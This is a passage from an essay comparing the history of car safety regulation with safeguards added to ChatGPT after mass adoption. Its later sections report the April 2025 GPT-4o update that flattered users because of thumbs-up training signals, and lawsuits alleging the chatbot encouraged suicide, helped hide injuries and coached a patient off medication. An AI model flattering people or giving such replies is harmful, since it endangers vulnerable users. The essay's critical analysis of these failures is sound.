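The evidence about the limit's return is better, because the limit applied mainly in towns. The transport minister, Leslie Hore-Belisha, compared the 52 weeks before its return with the 52 weeks after. He reported that deaths fell by 18.6% in town police districts and 10.3% in county ones (Hansard, 1936). If town deaths had fallen only as fast as county deaths, about 280 more people would have died in the towns that year.

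That number is rough. County districts contained built-up areas too, so the comparison may understate the limit's effect. It may also overstate the effect, because driving tests and marked pedestrian crossings arrived at about the same time, and the crossings would have helped most in towns. Casualties had already begun to fall. Hansard (1935) shows that they were 6% lower in the first three months of 1935 than a year earlier, despite 12% more vehicles, and the limit was in force for only the last fortnight of those months. In Hansard, Hore-Belisha credited "many measures" for the year's improvement.

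The police enforced the new limit, unlike the old one. They issued more than 75,000 speeding fines in its first calendar year, according to Crooked Timber. An earlier trial in Oxford had shown that a fixed speed limit made their job much easier. Within five months they prosecuted 164 people there for speeding, and charged only two of them with reckless driving as well. One MP took this as proof that the other 162 had done nothing dangerous, but it could equally mean that speeding is far easier to measure than recklessness is to prove.

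Drink-driving followed the same pattern. Before 1967, prosecutors in Britain had to show that a driver was too drunk to control the car properly. Parliament then set a blood alcohol limit and gave the police breathalysers. Annual deaths in drink-driving crashes have since fallen from 1,640 to about 300, according to Our World in Data's *How Britain built some of the world's safest roads* (2025).

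All these rules governed how people behaved around cars, which was the approach the motor trade preferred. The National "Safety First" Association, which motoring businesses largely funded, opposed both the driving test and the return of the speed limit, as Moran describes in *Crossing the Road in Britain, 1931-1976*. It wanted to educate the public instead, especially children.

### From crash research to the 1966 Act

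American carmakers also preferred to talk about drivers, but crash research gradually made that harder. Hugh DeHaven had survived an aircraft collision as a trainee pilot in the First World War and wanted to know why. His 1942 study of people who had lived through falls of 50 to 150 feet found that the human body can withstand enormous force if whatever it hits gives way and spreads the load. Later, at Cornell, he and his colleagues collected police and medical reports on car crashes to find out which parts of a car were injuring people.

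John Stapp, an air force doctor, rode rocket sleds to test how sudden a stop the human body could withstand. In 1954 he survived going from more than 600 mph to a standstill in under a second and a half. He urged carmakers to fit seat belts, pointing out that the air force was losing men in car crashes as well as plane crashes.

This work produced the idea of the second collision, in which the driver hits the inside of the car an instant after the car hits something else, such as a tree. Engineers can make the second collision less deadly even if nobody can prevent the first. The carmaker is therefore responsible for a steering column that impales drivers, even if bad driving caused the crash.

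Carmakers knew this by the mid-1950s. In 1956 Ford offered lap belts and a padded dashboard as options and advertised them heavily. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and much of the industry decided that safety did not sell, although many Ford buyers had ordered the options.

Governments introduced car safety rules in stages. In the early 1960s, several states required new cars to have lap belts or fittings for them. In 1964, Congress told the federal government to buy only cars with certain safety features. At Senate hearings in 1965, General Motors executives said the company had spent about $1.25 million on safety research the year before, when its profit was about $1.7 billion.

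Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* appeared that November. Its best-known chapter attacked the Chevrolet Corvair, whose rear suspension he blamed for crashes, and much of the rest dealt with the second collision and the industry's habit of blaming drivers. General Motors hired detectives to look for damaging information about him, as Third Bit's *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* recounts. In March 1966 the company's president apologised to Nader at a Senate hearing. The scandal brought the book far more publicity than it would otherwise have had.

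Nader's general argument held up better than his example of the Corvair. A federal review in 1972 concluded that the early model handled no worse than comparable cars, a finding Nader disputed. Congress had already acted on the general argument by passing the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which President Lyndon Johnson signed in September 1966. The act created the agency that became NHTSA and gave it power to set standards for every new vehicle.

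Congress wanted the first standards by January 1967. The agency was only a few months old, but it met the deadline because Congress had told it to base them on existing standards. The rules took effect for cars built from January 1968 and covered features that engineers already understood. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels.

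Binding rules came about 16 months after the Act became law. The regulatory lag was closer to 15 years if measured from the Cornell crash data of the early 1950s. Most of that time was spent deciding whether the federal government should regulate car design at all.

### How a standard and a recall work

A federal standard usually describes a test and the result a car must achieve. In the frontal crash test, the car hits a barrier at a set speed with instrumented dummies in its front seats, and the standard limits the forces on each dummy's head, chest and legs. The carmaker can choose how to meet those limits.

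The 1966 Act requires each standard to be practicable, to serve safety and to be stated in objective terms. In 1972 a federal appeals court enforced the last requirement. It accepted that NHTSA could demand technology that carmakers had not yet perfected, but it sent back a crash protection rule because the agency had specified the test dummy so loosely that two laboratories could have tested the same car and reached different results.

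In the United States, the manufacturer certifies on a label that a car meets every standard, and no official approves the car before it goes on sale. NHTSA later buys some cars from dealers and tests them, and a failure can lead to a recall and a fine. European countries use type approval, in which a public authority must approve a model before anyone can sell it. People who want AI models licensed "like cars" often want the European system, or what the FAA does with aircraft. American car regulation relies much more on manufacturers' own certification and the threat of being caught. The risk is that a manufacturer will design for the test, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions.

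A car can pass every test and still have a dangerous flaw, so the Act has a second route for defects. NHTSA collects complaints from owners. Under a law passed in 2000, manufacturers must also send it data on deaths, injuries and warranty claims. If investigators see a pattern, they open a preliminary evaluation and ask the maker for its records. A longer engineering analysis may follow, in which they examine parts and compare the failure rate with that of similar cars. NHTSA can then ask for a recall and, if the maker refuses, order one after giving it a chance to respond. The maker can fight the order in court, but most makers recall the cars before it gets that far.

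In a recall, the manufacturer writes to registered owners and offers a free remedy. The original 1966 Act required only the letter, so owners paid for repairs until Congress required manufacturers to cover them in 1974. Some owners still never bring the car in, which became a serious problem in the Takata airbag recall.

Recalls cover defects, and the lack of a newer safeguard is not a defect. The owner of a 1965 car without a shoulder belt had no right to one in 1968. The only general remedy for old cars was scrapping them.

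### Seat belts and airbags

Volvo put the three-point belt on sale in 1959 and let other manufacturers use the patent. The first US federal rules required lap belts throughout the car and shoulder belts in the front outer seats, where the two were often separate straps. American cars generally had the single three-point belt in front from the 1974 model year.

People did not always wear the seat belts their cars had. In 1970 the Australian state of Victoria required drivers and passengers to wear them, and deaths fell by 13% in a year, according to Crooked Timber. American politicians thought such a law was impossible and looked for protection that worked without the driver's help. NHTSA proposed rules that would in practice have required airbags or belts that fasten themselves.

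The industry resisted the rule. In April 1971 Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca of Ford urged President Nixon at the White House to hold it back. Nixon's taping system recorded the conversation. The agency delayed the rule and allowed a cheaper alternative, the ignition interlock, which stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up.

Most new cars of the 1974 model year had a seat-belt interlock, which kept the car from starting if someone in the front seat was unbelted. Drivers hated it. A bag of shopping on the passenger seat could keep a car from starting, and many owners disconnected the device. In October 1974 Congress forbade NHTSA to require interlocks and limited the warning buzzer to eight seconds. The same Act made recall repairs free. Public pressure, which is supposed to make a technology safer after mass adoption, had removed a safeguard that would have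 saved lives.

Each new administration then changed the airbag rule. President Ford's transport secretary replaced it with a demonstration programme, President Carter's restored it, and in 1981 President Reagan's NHTSA rescinded it before it took effect. State Farm, an insurer that would have to pay for the injuries, sued. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the agency had acted arbitrarily. NHTSA had rescinded the rule because it expected carmakers to choose automatic belts that people could detach, which might do little good, but it had not considered requiring airbags. The Court wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the airbag, and it counted about 60 rulemaking notices in the rule's history.

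In 1984 the transport secretary, Elizabeth Dole, ordered carmakers to phase in automatic protection from the 1987 model year, unless states with two-thirds of the population passed laws requiring people to wear belts. The industry then began spending heavily to support belt laws. New York passed the first that July, and most states followed within a few years, but too few of their laws met Dole's conditions to cancel the rule. In 1991 Congress required front airbags in all new cars from the 1998 model year and in light trucks a year later.

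Musk's claim that carmakers fought seat belt rules for years, although the numbers were obvious, is about half right. Carmakers opposed federal control of design before 1966 and fought airbags for most of two decades, but their record on belts is more mixed. Ford tried to sell belts in 1956, and after 1984 the companies paid to promote laws requiring people to wear them, mainly to avoid having to install airbags. Much of the resistance to belts came from the public. Airbags also found few buyers when General Motors offered them between 1974 and 1976. It sold about 10,000 cars with them, and the low demand supported its case against airbags.

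The delay over belts probably killed more people than the delay over airbags. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts* (2015) estimates that in 2013 belts saved 12,584 people and frontal airbags saved 2,388. In the early 1980s only about one American driver in seven wore a belt, though nearly every car had one. A law requiring people to wear belts needed no new hardware and applied to old and new cars at once.

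The airbag rule also had a flaw. The test required a bag strong enough to stop an unbelted man of average size, so early bags inflated with great force. They killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, many of them children and small adults. NHTSA had known that children sitting too close were at risk, but it changed the rule only after people had died. It relaxed the test in the late 1990s to permit gentler bags and later required systems that adjust to the person in the seat.

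### What the death rates show

In 1921 about 24 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. The rate was 5.5 in 1966, the year of the Act, and about 1.2 in 2024. It fell by 77% in the 45 years before the Act and by 78% in the 58 years after it, so the decline alone doesn't show that regulation worked, although it is the usual evidence for that claim.

Roads, drivers and medicine were improving throughout. Britain's road deaths per mile driven have fallen 22-fold since 1950, and Our World in Data attributes much of the fall to motorways, roundabouts and the campaign against drink-driving. Deaths per mile can also fall while total deaths rise. American road deaths rose from about 13,000 in 1921 to about 51,000 in 1966 because people drove so much more.

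*Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) separates the contribution of safety technology from everything else that affected road deaths. Charles Kahane, a statistician at NHTSA, started with the agency's studies of individual devices, which compare cars made just before a device was introduced with cars made just after. He then used records of fatal crashes to estimate how many more people would have died without the safety equipment in each vehicle.

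Kahane's example begins with 1,000 drivers who die in head-on crashes in cars with 1960 technology. Steering columns that absorb energy cut such deaths by 12.1%, which leaves 879. Three-point belts, if all the drivers wear them, cut those by another 42%, which leaves 510. Airbags cut the remainder by 25.3%, which leaves 381. Kahane in effect runs this calculation backwards. For every 381 belted drivers who die in such crashes in cars with all three devices, he infers that the devices saved 619 others.

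The total across all devices and crash types is 613,501 lives saved between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts account for more than 330,000 of them, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*. The death rate for people in cars and light trucks fell by 81% over the period. Kahane attributes a 56% cut in risk to the vehicle and to belt use, and a 57% cut to everything else. The two cuts multiply, so the remaining risk is 44% of 43%, or about 19% of the original.

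The total measures more than the effect of regulation, because it includes devices that carmakers fitted voluntarily or before a rule required them, and much of the gain from seat belts came from state laws on wearing them. Most of the benefit also came late. In 1975, seven years after the first standards, technology had cut the risk in the average car on the road by less than 10%, because many older cars were still in use. About 46% of the lives saved came in the last ten of the 53 years.

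### Peltzman's objection

Kahane's method largely takes crashes as given and estimates how many people would have died in them without the safety improvements, so it would miss any crash that happened because a driver felt safer. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, raised this possibility in 1975. He argued that drivers want to arrive quickly as well as safely, so when a car becomes safer to crash in, some of them will drive faster or less carefully.

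To test this, he used data from before the standards to predict what the death rate would have been without them, allowing for factors such as income, alcohol and the number of young drivers. Actual deaths up to 1972 roughly matched the prediction. Fewer vehicle occupants died than predicted, but more pedestrians and others outside the car did. He concluded that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023).

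Leon Robertson objected in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) that Peltzman had relied on national trends, while other studies had found that belts and the new designs substantially reduced occupant deaths. Crandall and Graham's *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984) found some riskier driving, but the engineering gains appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz's *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset.

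The idea that drivers offset safety improvements by taking more risks survived in a weaker form. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, concluded that the offset was sizeable but could not estimate it precisely. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) note that most earlier tests had found some offsetting, but had used aggregate data, which cannot show how individual drivers behaved. They studied individual drivers in Washington State and found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, which they took as a sign that drivers had traded the extra safety for quicker trips.

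Timing explains a good deal of Peltzman's original result. His data stopped in 1972. If the standards had lowered the risk in the average car by less than 10% even in 1975, the effect in his data was very small, and a forecast built on national trends could easily miss it. His evidence is consistent with drivers cancelling the benefit, but also with most of the benefit having yet to arrive. The second explanation is more plausible given what followed, at least for seat belts. To cancel the 42% cut in deaths in Kahane's example, drivers would have to drive about 1.7 times as dangerously because they had buckled up.

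He was right to look outside the car, though. The American standards focused on protecting occupants and for decades required almost nothing to make the fronts of vehicles less deadly to pedestrians. Pedestrian deaths in the United States rose from about 4,100 in 2009 to about 7,500 in 2022. Larger vehicles are one likely cause among several. In Britain, pedestrian deaths have fallen by 75% since 1990.

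### Leaded petrol

Crashes are easy to notice, but leaded petrol did harm that no crash investigator could have found. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking (burning fuel unevenly and losing power). A filling station in Dayton, Ohio, sold the first leaded petrol in February 1923.

The next year, five workers died after exposure to the compound at a refinery in New Jersey, and dozens more fell ill. The manufacturer suspended sales. At a federal conference in 1925, the industry argued that the deaths were a factory problem and that the trace in exhaust fumes was harmless. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had predicted that year that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government recognised the danger. This was an early example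 of the dilemma Collingridge described in 1980. A government committee then examined some 250 men, many of whom worked around cars, found no clear cases of poisoning from the fuel and saw no grounds for a ban. But it warned that harm might appear after longer exposure, and asked for further publicly funded research.

The industry paid for the research instead. For about 40 years the leading authority was Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory at the University of Cincinnati depended on money from the companies that made and sold the additive. He argued that lead occurs naturally in the body and does no damage below a fairly high threshold. He cited, among other evidence, villagers in rural Mexico who had lead in their bodies although they lived far from traffic. But they ate from lead-glazed pottery, so their lead levels were a poor guide to what was natural.

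Clair Patterson, a geochemist, was measuring lead in rocks to work out the age of the Earth, but lead from the surrounding air kept contaminating his samples. In 1965 he estimated that the typical American carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead. Kehoe had treated the normal level as safe, but everyone in his comparison had been exposed to lead.

The first big reduction in lead came partly because of new limits on smog. Carmakers needed catalytic converters to meet them, and lead ruins a converter, so from 1974 larger filling stations had to stock unleaded petrol. The Environmental Protection Agency also ordered refiners to cut the lead in ordinary petrol. The makers of the lead additive sued, and in 1976 a federal appeals court held that the agency could act on a significant risk without waiting for proof of harm. Average blood lead in the United States fell by 37% between 1976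 and 1980, closely following the fall in leaded petrol. This was far stronger evidence than anyone had when the agency wrote the rule.

The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, 98 years after the first sale, in Dayton.

People disagree about when the harm became known, so the regulatory lag is hard to measure. The first federal limits came almost 50 years after Henderson's warning but less than ten years after Patterson's paper. Industry-funded research had much of its effect between the warning and the paper, when it kept a serious suspicion from becoming an accepted fact.

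In a 2022 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, McFarland, Hauer and Reuben combined blood tests with records of leaded petrol use to work out how much lead Americans had absorbed as young children, then applied the relationship between lead and IQ found in earlier studies. The result depends on that relationship holding across a whole population. They concluded that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points to childhood lead exposure, or 2.6 each on average. People born in the late 1960s, just as the first crash standards took effect, had lost nearly six each.

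## Chatbots and the safeguards added after mass use

Consumer chatbots have followed the path of cars more closely than any other AI product. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when very few laws mentioned chatbots, and hundreds of millions of people started using it. Some families then blamed it for the deaths of relatives. Reporters and politicians pursued their cases, and OpenAI and legislators began adding safeguards to a product already in daily use.

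### How fast people took up cars and ChatGPT

OpenAI said in November 2023 that 100 million people used ChatGPT each week. By September 2026 it claimed more than 1 billion, according to *ChatGPT for Teens*, a product test by the Youth AI Safety Institute, which is part of the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media. American car registrations took about ten years after 1913 to see a similar tenfold increase, and four more decades to grow another sixfold.

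| Year | Cars registered in the US | Date | Weekly ChatGPT users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 8,000 | November 2023 | 100 million |
| 1913 | 1.2 million | April 2025 | 500 million |
| 1923 | 13.3 million | October 2025 | 800 million |
| 1965 | 75.3 million | September 2026 | More than 1 billion |

The car figures come from the Federal Highway Administration's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900* (1997). The two middle figures for ChatGPT come from OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

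These totals exaggerate the difference. A car cost many months' wages, while ChatGPT has a free version. The car figures also cover only one country, and a whole family could share one car. It is fairer to compare the totals relative to population. In 1923 there were about 12 cars for every 100 Americans, and ChatGPT's weekly users are now about 12 in every 100 people in the world. By that measure, ChatGPT is about as widespread as cars were in America 45 years before the first federal crash standards. But ChatGPT reached that level in less than four years, while cars took more than 23.

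### The update that flattered people

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, then its main model. The new version showed what AI researchers call sycophancy. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an April update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. In one stage of training, the model writes replies to many prompts, OpenAI scores the replies, and the training process makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, so this signal probably pushed the model towards agreement. OpenAI believes that this and several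 other changes, each of which had looked like an improvement on its own, together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

Before OpenAI released the update, a few of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, although users' approval is a poor way to detect flattery. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. It launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

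By Sunday 27 April the problem was obvious. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. The episode lasted five days, and the product had 500 million weekly users. Carmakers could not have changed cars already on the road this quickly in 1966, when most safety improvements reached only new cars.

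This is the best evidence so far that a company can repair an AI product after mass adoption. But the fault was easy to spot, since anyone who opened the app might run into it and many people posted examples online. Faults that show up only in long, private conversations are harder to notice.

The version OpenAI restored may have had serious faults too. Adam Raine, the 16-year-old at the centre of the best-known lawsuit, died on 11 April, two weeks before the sycophantic update. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT that August when it launched GPT-5. Many users were attached to the old model and protested, and within days the company gave it back to paying subscribers. Drivers' protests had similarly ended the seat-belt interlock in 1974, though that took an act of Congress. OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o on 13 February 2026.

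### Families sue

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports their allegation that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts and encouraged him to take his own life. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) describes further allegations about his death in Oregon's own suit against the company. The state alleges that ChatGPT helped him hide injuries from earlier attempts, offered to help write a suicide note, and discouraged him from leaving evidence of his preparations where someone might find it and stop him.

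OpenAI denies the Raines' allegations and argues that their son's "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT caused or contributed to any harm. Carmakers made a similar argument about reckless drivers before 1966, but courts eventually ruled that they should design for crashes because crashes are foreseeable. A court could reason the same way about distressed teenagers using chatbots. The Raines would still have to prove that the chatbot's replies contributed to their son's death.

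Families brought four more wrongful-death suits in November 2025. Other plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for violence against people who were not using it. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that the chatbot failed to recognise the threat in the suspect's conversations. Another suit concerns a man in Connecticut who killed his mother and then himself. James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, but prosecutors dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence.

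Two later lawsuits bear on whether late fixes worked. One concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026. Her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a plan for her to stop taking her medication in about 25 days and told her not to worry about her symptoms. According to IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her*, OpenAI had announced on 29 January that it would retire the model. Wan probably died on 12 February, the day before it did so. The medical examiner recorded a sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which does not establish that ChatGPT was responsible.

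Her parents' lawyers point to OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for how its models should behave. Users cannot override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, while the guidance on regulated medical advice has less force. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* quotes the complaint: "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed". This resembles the argument about steering columns, that a safer design existed and the maker chose not to use it. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said its newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent care.

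The other suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide on 22 April 2026. By then OpenAI had introduced parental controls and a system for estimating users' ages, but his parents allege that 23 days before he died, he asked ChatGPT about ending his life, and that nobody warned them, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).

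### States sue, and courts have yet to decide

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. British Columbia followed in September, eight more American states on 14 October, and Oregon on 17 November. Oregon is seeking at least $2.035 billion. Republican attorneys general filed seven of the eight October suits. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) contrasts the October group with the 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023.

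*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without good grounds that ChatGPT was safe. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and of using flattery and imitated emotion to make people dependent on the product. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) notes that the states did not wait for federal AI rules. Consumer protection law lets them sue now, and cases under it generally depend on whether a company misled people. A state, unlike the families, may therefore be able to win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

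OpenAI replies that its protections for young people lead the industry and that no system is perfect. It says it wants rules that apply to every AI company.

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have lost or settled any of these cases. California courts have combined many of the private suits into one coordinated proceeding. The closest thing to a precedent is a case against Character.AI, a smaller company whose chatbots play fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued it in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her case proceed, including claims that treated the app as a defective product. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had a licensing deal with it, agreed to settle with her and several other families. Settling these cases leaves it unclear what the law requires of other companies.

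### What OpenAI and California added

A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI published a plan for the next 120 days. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI had begun sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower model that applied safety guidelines more consistently. OpenAI added parental controls the same month. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can block use at certain hours and receive an alert in some high-risk situations. An employee reviews the flagged content before any alert is sent.

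In October 2025 OpenAI updated its default model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) claims that the update cut unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%. In January 2026 OpenAI added age prediction, which uses a separate model to estimate whether someone is under 18 from signals such as what they talk about and when they use ChatGPT. OpenAI gives people it believes are minors a more restricted version. In August 2026 it combined these and other features in ChatGPT for Teens.

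California's legislature also moved unusually fast. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "companion chatbots", defined broadly enough that ChatGPT probably qualifies. Operators must have and publish a procedure for responding to suicidal users that includes referring them to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them that the chatbot is an AI and remind them to take a break at least every three hours during continuing use. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

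The regulatory lag for chatbots was about 14 months, counting from Garcia's lawsuit, compared with about 15 years for car crashworthiness. At least one case of late regulation is therefore compatible with the weak claim that AI needs a shorter delay than cars had.

But SB 243 is less demanding than a crash standard, which requires a car to pass a measured test. It mainly requires chatbot operators to have a procedure and publish it. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number is of little use without a count of the users who needed a referral and did not get one.

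### A rare problem among 800 million people

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, the calculation is:

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week.

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of emotional dependence on ChatGPT and that 0.07%, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It warned that these estimates were rough and that the groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added together.

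The 1.2 million figure does not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Around 5% of American adults seriously think about suicide in a typical year, so a product with hundreds of millions of users will have many suicidal users regardless of its effect on them. Some turn to a chatbot because they are already in trouble, and some may get useful help from it. The estimate also depends on OpenAI's method for detecting such conversations, which will miss some people and wrongly include others.

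It does show how many people a small fault could reach. If, to take an invented example, 1% of those 1.2 million people received a dangerous reply, that would be 12,000 people a week. An improvement of 65% would still leave 4,200, and growth to 1 billion users would raise that to 5,250. A percentage improvement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many bad replies remain. KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self harm* reports that independent clinicians reviewing deliberately difficult cases found 52% fewer problematic answers than with GPT-4o. This is substantial progress, but neither percentage measures how often ordinary users still get a bad answer.

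For a few days in April 2025, OpenAI gave its users a markedly more sycophantic model before restoring the previous one. Comparing conversations from before, during and after that period could help show whether sycophancy makes distress worse, though the period was short and the result might be inconclusive. Only OpenAI has the full records needed for this comparison.

### Independent tests

Common Sense Media (2025) and a Stanford mental health lab tested ChatGPT and three rivals in November 2025. The chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, a danger already in the news, but they consistently failed to recognise other conditions that affect young people.

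The Youth AI Safety Institute's later test is more informative because it used the same prompts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. Three psychiatrists first reviewed 390 mental health prompts and judged that 201 called for a referral to a source of help. Testers then sent the prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| Share of replies to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
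|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Gave at least one of these | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged telling a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts and could be chance. The drop in hotline referrals on depression prompts, from 63% of replies to 3%, is harder to attribute to chance. On substance use prompts, referrals rose from 4% to 58%. The clinicians thought much of the advice was sound and some of it better than before. For example, ChatGPT refused to give a teenager with signs of an eating disorder a minimum calorie target and urged her to see a doctor.

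Replies also became much shorter. Before the launch, virtually every reply to the 201 prompts contained a follow-up question, often one that checked whether the teenager was in immediate danger, but afterwards only 13% did. Someone at OpenAI may have had good reasons for wanting shorter replies and not expected the change to remove a safety check from most of them.

The testers triggered few parental alerts. They linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parents' accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders explicitly for up to an hour, but no alerts arrived. OpenAI told them that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and then updated its help page to say so. Some of the test accounts had been linked for longer than that. Accounts that testers had used for weeks produced four alerts: two within an hour, one after three hours and one after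 three days.

Age prediction also failed when tested. Testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days on puberty, middle school and locker combinations. They also told ChatGPT they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged that age in its replies, but OpenAI's system never moved the accounts to the teenage version.

The Institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The prompt results are more useful than the rating, which depends on how much risk the Institute is willing to accept. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the comparison cannot show that the teenage settings caused the decline. The Institute also did not measure how consistently its testers scored replies. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that the OpenAI Foundation partly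 funds the Institute, which if anything makes the harsh rating more credible. OpenAI told Engadget that a technical problem may also have delayed the alerts.

Even if the alerts work, they protect only the families that set them up. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* argues from experience with social media that parental controls fail most families because people do not understand or use them. Many people did not use seat belts either until states required them to. The Institute also worries that the features give parents false confidence. Parents who expect an alert may pay less attention themselves, which is close to Peltzman's objection about drivers.

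### What a fast repair depends on

A fair argument for making AI safe after mass adoption is that chatbots avoid the worst part of the car's history, the years of waiting for old cars to wear out. When OpenAI improves its hosted model, everyone who uses it gets the improvement, including people who never read a safety notice. In Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute*, the institute's Robbie Torney cites seat belts as a reason for optimism, provided that the industry commits to independent testing and shared standards.

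The same power can remove a safeguard from everyone at once. A seat belt stays in the car when the manufacturer brings out a new model, but a chatbot can stop asking whether someone is safe after an update that nobody thought of as a safety change. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. A test passed in July is therefore weak evidence about the product on sale in September, and independent testers need weeks to repeat their work.

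Outsiders also know less about chatbots than they did about cars. Crash researchers could use police and medical reports, and carmakers must now report deaths and injuries. Most of the evidence about chatbots is on the developers' servers. Families can sometimes recover a relative's conversations, and courts can order a company to hand over more, but both usually happen after someone has died. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing its 0.15% estimate voluntarily, but a regulator would have to rely on the company to find out whether the number has since risen.

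Chatbots are therefore quicker to repair than cars, but their faults are harder to notice and the repairs are harder to check. Better access to data and regular outside testing would address much of this without any advance in AI research. Still, if chatbots contributed to the deaths that prompted the repairs, the faults were found too late to prevent those deaths.

### Social media took longer

Facebook opened to the general public in 2006. In 2023, 42 attorneys general sued its owner, Meta, over harm to young people. Australia began barring under-16s from major social media platforms in December 2025. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. That August Meta settled with nearly every American state and territory for up to $18 billion, according to Geo News' *Meta settles with teen during trial testing claims social media caused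 depression* (2026). UA.News' *Snap settles lawsuit over alleged harm to teenagers’ mental health* puts the amount at nearly $17 billion. Meta also agreed to change how Facebook and Instagram work for teenagers, by which time people who had joined Facebook at 13 in 2006 were in their early thirties.

The first state sued OpenAI three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch. One reason for the difference is that the lawyers already had experience with similar cases. The October suits repeat many of the claims against Meta, and the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents the Habib family, was founded to sue social media companies. Parents and legislators had also spent years hearing that a free app could harm children. But chatbots change faster than social networks did, and OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o before any jury heard a case about it.

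## Open-weight models and the limits of recall

OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic update in about a day because every copy of the model ran on servers it controlled. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot withdraw the copies others have downloaded. Carmakers cannot pull back the cars they have sold either, but they can at least write to the owners and offer a repair, and most of the cars get fixed over several years.

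### The Takata recall

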